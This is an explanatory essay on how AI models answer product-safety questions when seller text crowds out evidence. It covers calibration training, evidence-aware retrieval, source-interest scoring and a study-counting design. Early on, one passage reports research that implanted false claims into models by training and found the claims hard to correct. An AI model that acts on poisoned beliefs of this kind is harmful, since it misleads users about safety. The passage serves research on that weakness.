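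A single rating for each source would still be too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tests a related problem by giving fictional informants a record of accuracy and having them explain the same event in either natural or spiritual terms. The same design would work for a manufacturer that had been right about melting points and then made a claim about its product's effects on the kidneys.

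Correcting a model after it has absorbed a claim may be harder. When Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, belief in the false claims fell only slightly. Most of the claims also survived a four-turn debate with another model, though some that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, did not. The claim that mica is safe to eat is unlikely to contradict a model's existing knowledge. Developers could use the technique that implanted the false claims to add true ones, for instance by training on varied documents that explain that nobody has tested mica by mouth. But the experiments implanted definite claims, so it is unclear whether a model would learn the appropriate degree of doubt.

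### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The methods above change what a model reads, but developers can also train its stated confidence directly. Igoe and colleagues, whose tests found that untrained models stated poor probabilities for biological hypotheses, trained Qwen3 on 96,000 such hypotheses. For each probability *p* that it stated, the model received a reward of 1 − (*p* − *o*)², which is one minus its Brier score for that hypothesis (*o* is the outcome, 1 or 0). If a hypothesis has a true chance *q*, the average reward is

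1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

Only the last term depends on the model's answer, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The first stage of training rewards a model for matching the frequency of words in text. This reward depends instead on how an experiment turned out, so another 900 pages with the answer "safe" would not change it.

The team also trained a *classifier*, a version of the model that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it in text. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between the stated probability and the share of hypotheses that proved true.

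| | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration gap | Ranks a true hypothesis above a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0 points | 50% |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.334 | 31 points | 66% |
| Qwen3 after training | 0.193 | 3 points | 77% |
| Classifier | 0.177 | 7 points | 82% |

Training also nearly eliminated Qwen3's overreaction to each new result. Having the model reason in writing before answering didn't improve it further. A simpler method, rescaling an untrained model's probabilities afterwards, improved calibration almost as much as training did, but by design it could not improve the ranking.

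To see whether these skills carry over to new subjects, the researchers trained the classifier on two of the three fields and tested it on the third. They split the Brier score into parts by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities:

Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

Here *w*ₖ is the share of forecasts in group *k*, *p*ₖ their average, *o*ₖ the share that proved true, and *o* the share true overall. The first sum measures poor calibration. The second, called *resolution*, measures how well the forecasts separate true hypotheses from false ones. The table shows how much of the improvement from full training remained when the classifier was trained without examples from the field.

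| Field left out of training | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of drugs on genes | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Genes that cancer cells depend on | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
| Genetic variants and human traits | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

The classifier kept much of its calibration in a new field but almost none of its improvement in ranking hypotheses. The cancer genes were the only case where it scored better than someone who always answered 50%.

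Igoe and colleagues point out that the transfer may have happened because they made exactly half of the hypotheses true in every field. A classifier could therefore carry over the habit of answering near 50% without learning anything general about evidence. That habit would work badly where the proportion of true hypotheses is different. If 5% of a group of additives were harmful, a forecaster who knew only that rate should give each additive a 5% chance, which would score 0.048, while answering 50% would score 0.25.

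For mica, good calibration might be acceptable without the ability to rank, because a model that can't tell safe additives from harmful ones should give them all the same middling confidence. But each training example for this model contained at least two experimental results, so it was never trained on the case that matters most here, in which there are none.

### When nobody knows the answer

This kind of training needs known outcomes, and undone science has none. Developers can't compute the reward for "mica harms the kidneys" until someone finds out whether it does. They can train on well-studied substances and hope the calibration carries over, but the transfer results show how uncertain that is. Good average calibration can also hide serious overconfidence about a small group of little-studied products.

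One substitute is to use questions that were open when the evidence was gathered but that later research settled. A developer could show a model the early trials of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which suggested a benefit, and score its forecast against the later trials that counted deaths. The model's training data would have to exclude the outcome, which is hard to arrange for famous cases. Few such questions exist, and with 100 questions to which a model assigned a 50% probability, chance alone could move the share that proved true by about 10 points either way.

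Settled questions are also not a random sample. If regulators order tests mainly on substances that look dangerous, a model trained on the results will overestimate the risks of untested substances. It will underestimate them if companies volunteer only the products they expect to pass. To adjust for this, a developer would need to know how the questions were chosen for study.

Expert judgements are available sooner, so a developer could train a model to predict whether a panel will call an additive safe, call it unsafe, or say that it cannot assess it. Nobody knows whether mica is safe, for example, but EFSA's panel has publicly concluded that it cannot assess it. The Brier score extends to three outcomes by adding up the squared errors. For mica, a model that put 80% on "safe", 5% on "unsafe" and 15% on "cannot assess" would score 0.64 + 0.0025 + 0.7225, or about 1.37. One that put 85%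 on "cannot assess", 10% on "safe" and 5% on "unsafe" would score 0.035, and lower scores are better. This training would therefore reward a model for identifying open questions.

It would also teach the model to imitate panels, including their mistakes and their dependence on company data. Panels have assessed only a small part of what people ask about. Expert ratings vary in quality, and Tayebi Arasteh's official grades came mostly from an automatic score. The model might also learn shortcuts, such as answering "cannot assess" for any additive with an obscure name.

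Developers could get many more examples by taking additives that scientists have studied thoroughly, such as acesulfame K, showing the model all the studies, a few or none, and scoring its forecasts against the full record. This would give the model practice with missing evidence, which Igoe and colleagues left out of their training. The model must not have learned about the hidden studies in earlier training, so developers might need to use invented names or a fresh corpus. When the model sees no studies, the correct forecast would be the share of such additives that turned out to be safe, but that share would be based only on additives that somebody had thought worth studying.

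## What could be corrected in retrieval?

A search tool lets a model read about a product when someone asks, so developers can correct what it reads without retraining it. If someone asks a chatbot whether edible glitter is safe, for example, the system searches for pages, ranks them and passes the top few to the model, which writes an answer. Sellers' text can crowd out evidence at each step. Researchers have tested remedies for several of these steps, though not on questions about product safety.

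### Searching and ranking

A search can fail because a product and its ingredients go by different names. EFSA's opinion refers to mica as potassium aluminium silicate, so a search for "edible glitter" may return only shops. A better system would find out what the glitter contains, search for every name of each ingredient, and always check regulators' databases. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) recommends deliberately retrieving dissenting views, since ordinary searches seldom do. There are no toxicity studies of mica, so a search for "harmful" would find none, but a search for "insufficient data" might find EFSA's opinion.

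AI search tools may already favour shops less than ordinary search engines do. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which AI search engines, unlike Google, favoured third-party pages over companies' own. This helps only if the third-party pages do more than repeat the manufacturer's material. The paper also describes an audit in which Wikipedia was the most cited website, but Wikipedia's editors kept the origins of the Monsanto review out of its articles for years.

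Ranking systems usually favour pages that resemble the question, so a question about glitter safety is more likely to bring up a shop's "Is our glitter safe?" page than a long opinion on silicates. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks medical articles by the quality of their evidence. It retrieves 15 articles per question from more than four million in PubMed, a medical database. It gives each article one to seven points for its type of publication and a bonus if it is recent. A language model then assesses the methods, including randomisation and blinding, and how well the article fits the patient in the question.

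The researchers report that the new ranking of articles improved accuracy by up to 11.4 percentage points. That largest gain was for Llama 3 8B, which answered 44.0% of medical exam questions correctly with the new ranking and 32.6% with ordinary retrieval. But it scored 38.7% with no relevant articles, so ordinary retrieval had made it worse, and the new ranking raised its score above that baseline by only 5.3 points. For three other models, the gain over having no relevant articles was 2.4 to 4.0 points, which could be chance on 300 questions.

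One part of the system could make commercial skew worse because it drops articles that disagree with most of the others, unless it has rated them as reliable. If seven published studies found no harm and three found harm, it would be most likely to drop the three.

### Sorting pages by the writer's interest

The criteria that Sun and colleagues list do not include who paid for the study. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a check that comes closer to considering this. After the search, a system would examine each page's relationship to the question, then pass the page on, pass it on with a note about the relationship, exclude it, or send it for review.

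People rate the page from 0 to 1 on four points: the publisher's stake in the answer (*I*), how strongly the page argues for one side (*A*), how far it hides the stake (*O*), and how independent it looks (*P*). The score is

(*I* × *A* × *O* × *P*)^(1/4).

A blog that earns undisclosed commission on glitter, with ratings of 1, 0.5, 1 and 1, scores 0.84. A shop that openly sells the glitter might get 1 for its stake and 1 for advocacy, but 0 for hiding the stake. Its score would then be zero because the ratings are multiplied together. The score is designed to catch hidden interests, so ten openly commercial pages could all pass and be the only pages the model reads.

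To try out the score, two reviewers divided 200 real web pages between them, ten for each of 20 questions. They could rate 186, and 72 of those (39%) scored at least 0.5. The share was 55% for product recommendations and 20% for a group of questions that included health. Removing every page that scored at least 0.5 left 62% of the evidence, counting higher-ranked pages more heavily, and at least three pages for 19 of the 20 questions. A stricter cutoff of 0.4 left 46% of the evidence.

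These figures describe a trade-off, but they can't show that the method improves answers, because the researchers didn't generate any. Each page got only one rating, so it is unclear whether two people would agree. A separate program used the wording of questions to decide which ones needed a check. It missed about half of those that did, and those questions were artificial. The three-page minimum counts pages rather than studies, so pages from three shops would satisfy it.

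### Reading copies as copies

A model may still count one claim several times when it reads the pages. Schuster and colleagues found that a claim that appeared twice could outweigh one from a government source, and they trained Gemma 3 4B to resist this effect. An unchanged copy of the model, the teacher, received two conflicting tables. They gave a second copy the same tables with one repeated, and trained it to match the teacher's answer probabilities. They also trained it to match the teacher when neither table was repeated, so that it would keep its preferences between sources.

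The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced table by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model's preference for a government agency over an unsourced table fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so 72.5% of it remained.

This is a large improvement from little training, and it carried over to sources the model hadn't trained on. But the copies were exact, the tables were invented, and the researchers trained only this one small model. Their method also preserves the model's original preferences. If the model already favored any official-sounding name, a company's neutrally named institute would keep that advantage.

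Zhang and colleagues tried to change how models weigh evidence without training them. In their scenarios, which involved things like misplaced binders, some models could name the more accurate observer but still ignore the difference in accuracy. The researchers gave three Qwen models a structured record of the facts in each scenario, organised by source and by the original observation behind each message. They then added a general rule to consider each source's past accuracy and the quality and independence of the evidence.

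The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved when the two observers exchanged track records.

| Model | Original text | Facts restated in prose | Structured record | Record and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |

For the two larger models, the structured record did about as well as plain prose, and most of the gain came from the rule, which added 39.2 and 47.2 points. The smallest model still did not use track records, but the rule made it more sensitive to whether two messages were based on separate observations or one shared observation. That difference moved its choices by 58 points with the rule and 36 with the record alone.

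Under the rule, repeated reports of the same evidence also shouldn't count as independent support, but this part largely failed. When a second messenger passed on an observation the model already had, choices still moved by 8 to 17 points, depending on the model, compared with 7 to 16 in the original text. Telling a model to discount copies is apparently less effective than telling it to consider who has been right before.

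### Two papers from one trial

Copies are harder to spot when each contains something new. A single drug trial can produce a main report, a paper on side effects and a long-term follow-up. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate studies. In one case, on the migraine drug erenumab, a model read the main report of the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or a report of another trial, ARISE.

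In all three original cases about related papers, GPT-5.5 picked out the separate trial ten times out of ten when asked. But when it had to combine the evidence, it marked the later paper from the *same* trial as independent support every time. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats.

The researchers then gave the models trial identifiers and told them to group the papers by trial. In two new cases, GPT-5.5 went from making the error in four out of five runs to making it in none, and it still counted the separate trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error every time even with the grouping. Ministral 3 8B improved in one case and gave no usable answers in the other.

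This test is more realistic than one with invented tables because it used real papers and trials, but it is still tiny. Repeating the same prompt five times shows whether a model is consistent, not whether the remedy works across medicine. The researchers had also chosen the passages and worked out which papers belonged together, which is much of the work the remedy requires.

### Answering when pages disagree

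A model may answer too confidently even when it has read the right pages. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), studies have found that AI search engines often answer questions they can't answer accurately instead of declining. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, July 2026) describes a system that measures disagreement before the model writes anything.

A small model reads each of five passages and scores how strongly it supports each possible answer. If passage *i* gives answer *j* a score of *e*ᵢⱼ and there are *M* possible answers, the passage's belief in that answer and its remaining uncertainty are

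*b*ᵢⱼ = *e*ᵢⱼ / (*M* + Σ *e*ᵢⱼ) and *u*ᵢ = *M* / (*M* + Σ *e*ᵢⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the answers. With two possible answers and a score of 8 for "safe", a passage has 80% belief in "safe" and 20% uncertainty. The system combines the passages one at a time and turns 60% of any conflict between them into uncertainty. It answers directly if the final uncertainty is below 35%, explains the disagreement if it is between 35% and 65%, and otherwise declines to answer.

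The researchers tested the system on benchmark questions with automated retrieval. When the retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory, 34.8% of its answers contained unsupported or false statements, compared with 45.3% for the best rival system. It acknowledged real conflicts 51% of the time, compared with 35%. It also declined to answer more often (39% against 25%), which by itself would reduce false statements, but a separate measure of factual accuracy improved too. An answer took 2.1 seconds, compared with 1.2 for ordinary retrieval.

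The method would do badly on mica. The system treats every passage as a separate and equally reliable observation, so the uncertainty falls from 20% to 4% when two shops agree, and to 0.03% when five do. EFSA's opinion supports neither "safe" nor "harmful", so the system might score it like an irrelevant page, and it would then have no effect.

The scoring model might instead treat "cannot be assessed" as a rival answer, with the same 80% belief. The result would then depend on the order in which the system combined the sources. If it combined four shops and then EFSA, the uncertainty would be 48%, and the system would explain the disagreement. If it began with EFSA and then added the shops, the uncertainty would be 2%, and the system would answer "safe". A ranking that correctly put the regulator first could therefore produce the worse answer. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding source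 credibility in future work, but the system would still need to group the copies.

Citations don't solve this problem either. *Cited but Unused* (2026) discusses evidence that a model's answer may not come from the passage it cites, so an answer based on shop pages could still cite EFSA. Few people would check, so any important caveat has to be in the answer itself. In one study that *User First Intelligence* cites, people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary.

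| Remedy | Tested on | Did the test measure answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by quality of evidence (Sun and colleagues) | Real searches of PubMed | Yes, on exam questions |
| Measuring conflict (Hossain and colleagues) | Automated retrieval for benchmark questions | Yes |
| Sorting by hidden interest (Zhou and colleagues) | 200 real web pages | No |
| Grouping papers by trial (Krishna and colleagues) | Chosen passages from real papers | Yes, in a few cases |
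| Training against repetition (Schuster and colleagues) | Invented tables | Yes, as probabilities |
| Records and a weighting rule (Zhang and colleagues) | Invented scenarios | Yes, as choices |

### A design that counts studies

A system for safety questions could combine several of these ideas by treating the study, not the page, as its unit of evidence. Nobody seems to have tested the whole design, but it would work like this:

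1. Search for the substance under all its names, in regulators' files and research databases as well as on the web.
2. Trace every page to the study it is based on. Pages that cite no study go into a group of their own.
3. Label each study with its type, size, length, funder and the harms it looked for. If nobody can tell who paid, the label should be "unknown", not "independent".
4. Count the separate studies, and then count how many of them had no funding from an interested party.
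5. Rate the certainty of the evidence for each harm, and only then write the answer.

Medical reviewers already do much of this by hand. Krishna and colleagues note that Cochrane's handbook tells reviewers to link all the reports of one study and keep the useful details from each. They also cite Aggregator, a program that finds articles that probably come from the same registered trial.

For the last step, the system could use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Cochrane and many other organisations use. GRADE rates how certain we can be about one particular outcome, such as kidney damage, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe people starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

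- the studies have flaws that could bias them
- their results disagree
- they tested different people, doses or outcomes from the ones in question
- they have too little data
- there are signs that some studies were never published

Reviewers using GRADE can lower their rating of the certainty of evidence or raise it, for instance if an effect is very large. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a medical retrieval system, Quicker, that already uses GRADE to evaluate evidence.

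Suppose a sweet contains a made-up additive, Q. The search finds two studies and 200 web pages that call Q safe. Of the pages, 178 cite no study and 22 repeat one of the two. In one study, which the manufacturer paid for, 80 rats ate Q for 90 days. In the other, a publicly funded university randomly assigned 60 volunteers to take Q or a placebo for four weeks, and nobody developed kidney damage. The human evidence is first rated high because the trial was randomised, then lowered to moderate because only 30 people took Q, and to low because four weeks is much shorter than the years over which people might eat it.

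The answer could read:

> Nobody knows whether additive Q is safe to eat for years. Two studies have tested for kidney damage, and neither found any. The manufacturer paid for one, which lasted 90 days and used rats. A university ran the other, in which 30 people took Q for four weeks. The certainty that Q doesn't damage the kidneys is low, because the human study was short and too small to rule out harm to as many as one person in ten. The search found no studies on cancer or pregnancy. Many websites call Q safe, but they rely on these two studies or cite none.

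The system should say that EFSA found no oral toxicity studies of mica and could not assess its safety. That answer would be the same with 2,000 pages instead of 200. The system should not give a GRADE rating, since even "very low" would suggest there was some evidence to rate.

Zhou and colleagues describe a fair way to test this kind of system. Researchers would save one set of pages for each question, generate answers from it with and without the correction, and have people judge the answers without knowing which ones used the correction. Running the search again for each version would confuse the effect of the correction with changes in the search results.

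### What it would cost

Tracing pages to studies would probably cause the most errors. Shops rarely cite anything, and the databases that could help have gaps. OpenAlex, a large open index of research, has two unlinked records for one *Nature* article, for example (*OpenAlex*, 2025). A program that trusted the index could count that article twice. If the system instead wrongly merged the two studies of Q, it would discard half of the evidence.

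Funding labels would often be missing or wrong. InfluenceMapper could read disclosures automatically, but it can't find undisclosed funding, and its developers could not classify many of the organisations it found. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes papers whose authors disclosed company funding but still declared no competing interests. A program that read only the declaration would label those papers independent.

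A system that excluded all company research would be easier to build but often worse. Company-funded drug trials do as well as others on the usual quality checks, and without the manufacturer's study we would know less about Q. A better system would show who funded each study and use GRADE to lower the rating for a specific flaw or for signs of missing studies. It could still miss unfavourable trials that a sponsor has hidden well, because these leave few signs.

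For some products, the manufacturer may have written everything the search finds. Excluding those pages could leave the system unable to answer even "What is this made of?", which the manufacturer probably knows best. The system could instead use company pages for ingredients and particle size, then say it found no independent evidence on safety. Users might find this frustrating or read it as a warning that the product is dangerous, so developers would have to test the wording on people as well as models.

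### Could the gaps guide research?

Better retrieval can reveal that nobody has tested the effects of swallowing mica, but learning those effects would require a new study. A system that counts studies would at least record where research is missing. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that platforms can already log which documents a system retrieved, which passages the model received and what it cited. If the log also recorded the harm in question and the number of studies found, a funder could see, for example, that thousands of people had asked about a product's effects in pregnancy and that the search had found no studies.

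This would be new information, because publication counts can't show which gaps people want filled. Questions to a chatbot are a rough measure of that.

Counts of users' questions are also easy to distort. An advertising campaign or a frightening news story would raise the number of questions without making a product more dangerous, and a company could use automated questions to draw attention to a rival's ingredient. Workers exposed to an obscure industrial chemical may not know its name, so they can't ask about it. An empty search result may mean that the search was poor or that the studies are confidential. A specialist would have to check each gap before anyone spent money on it, and the chatbot companies would have to release the totals without exposing what individuals had asked.

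Funders might still ignore the list, since the EPA's list of 13 priority chemicals had little visible effect on research. Logged questions would be more useful to a funder that had already set money aside for such gaps, or to a regulator that could require the manufacturer to pay for the study.
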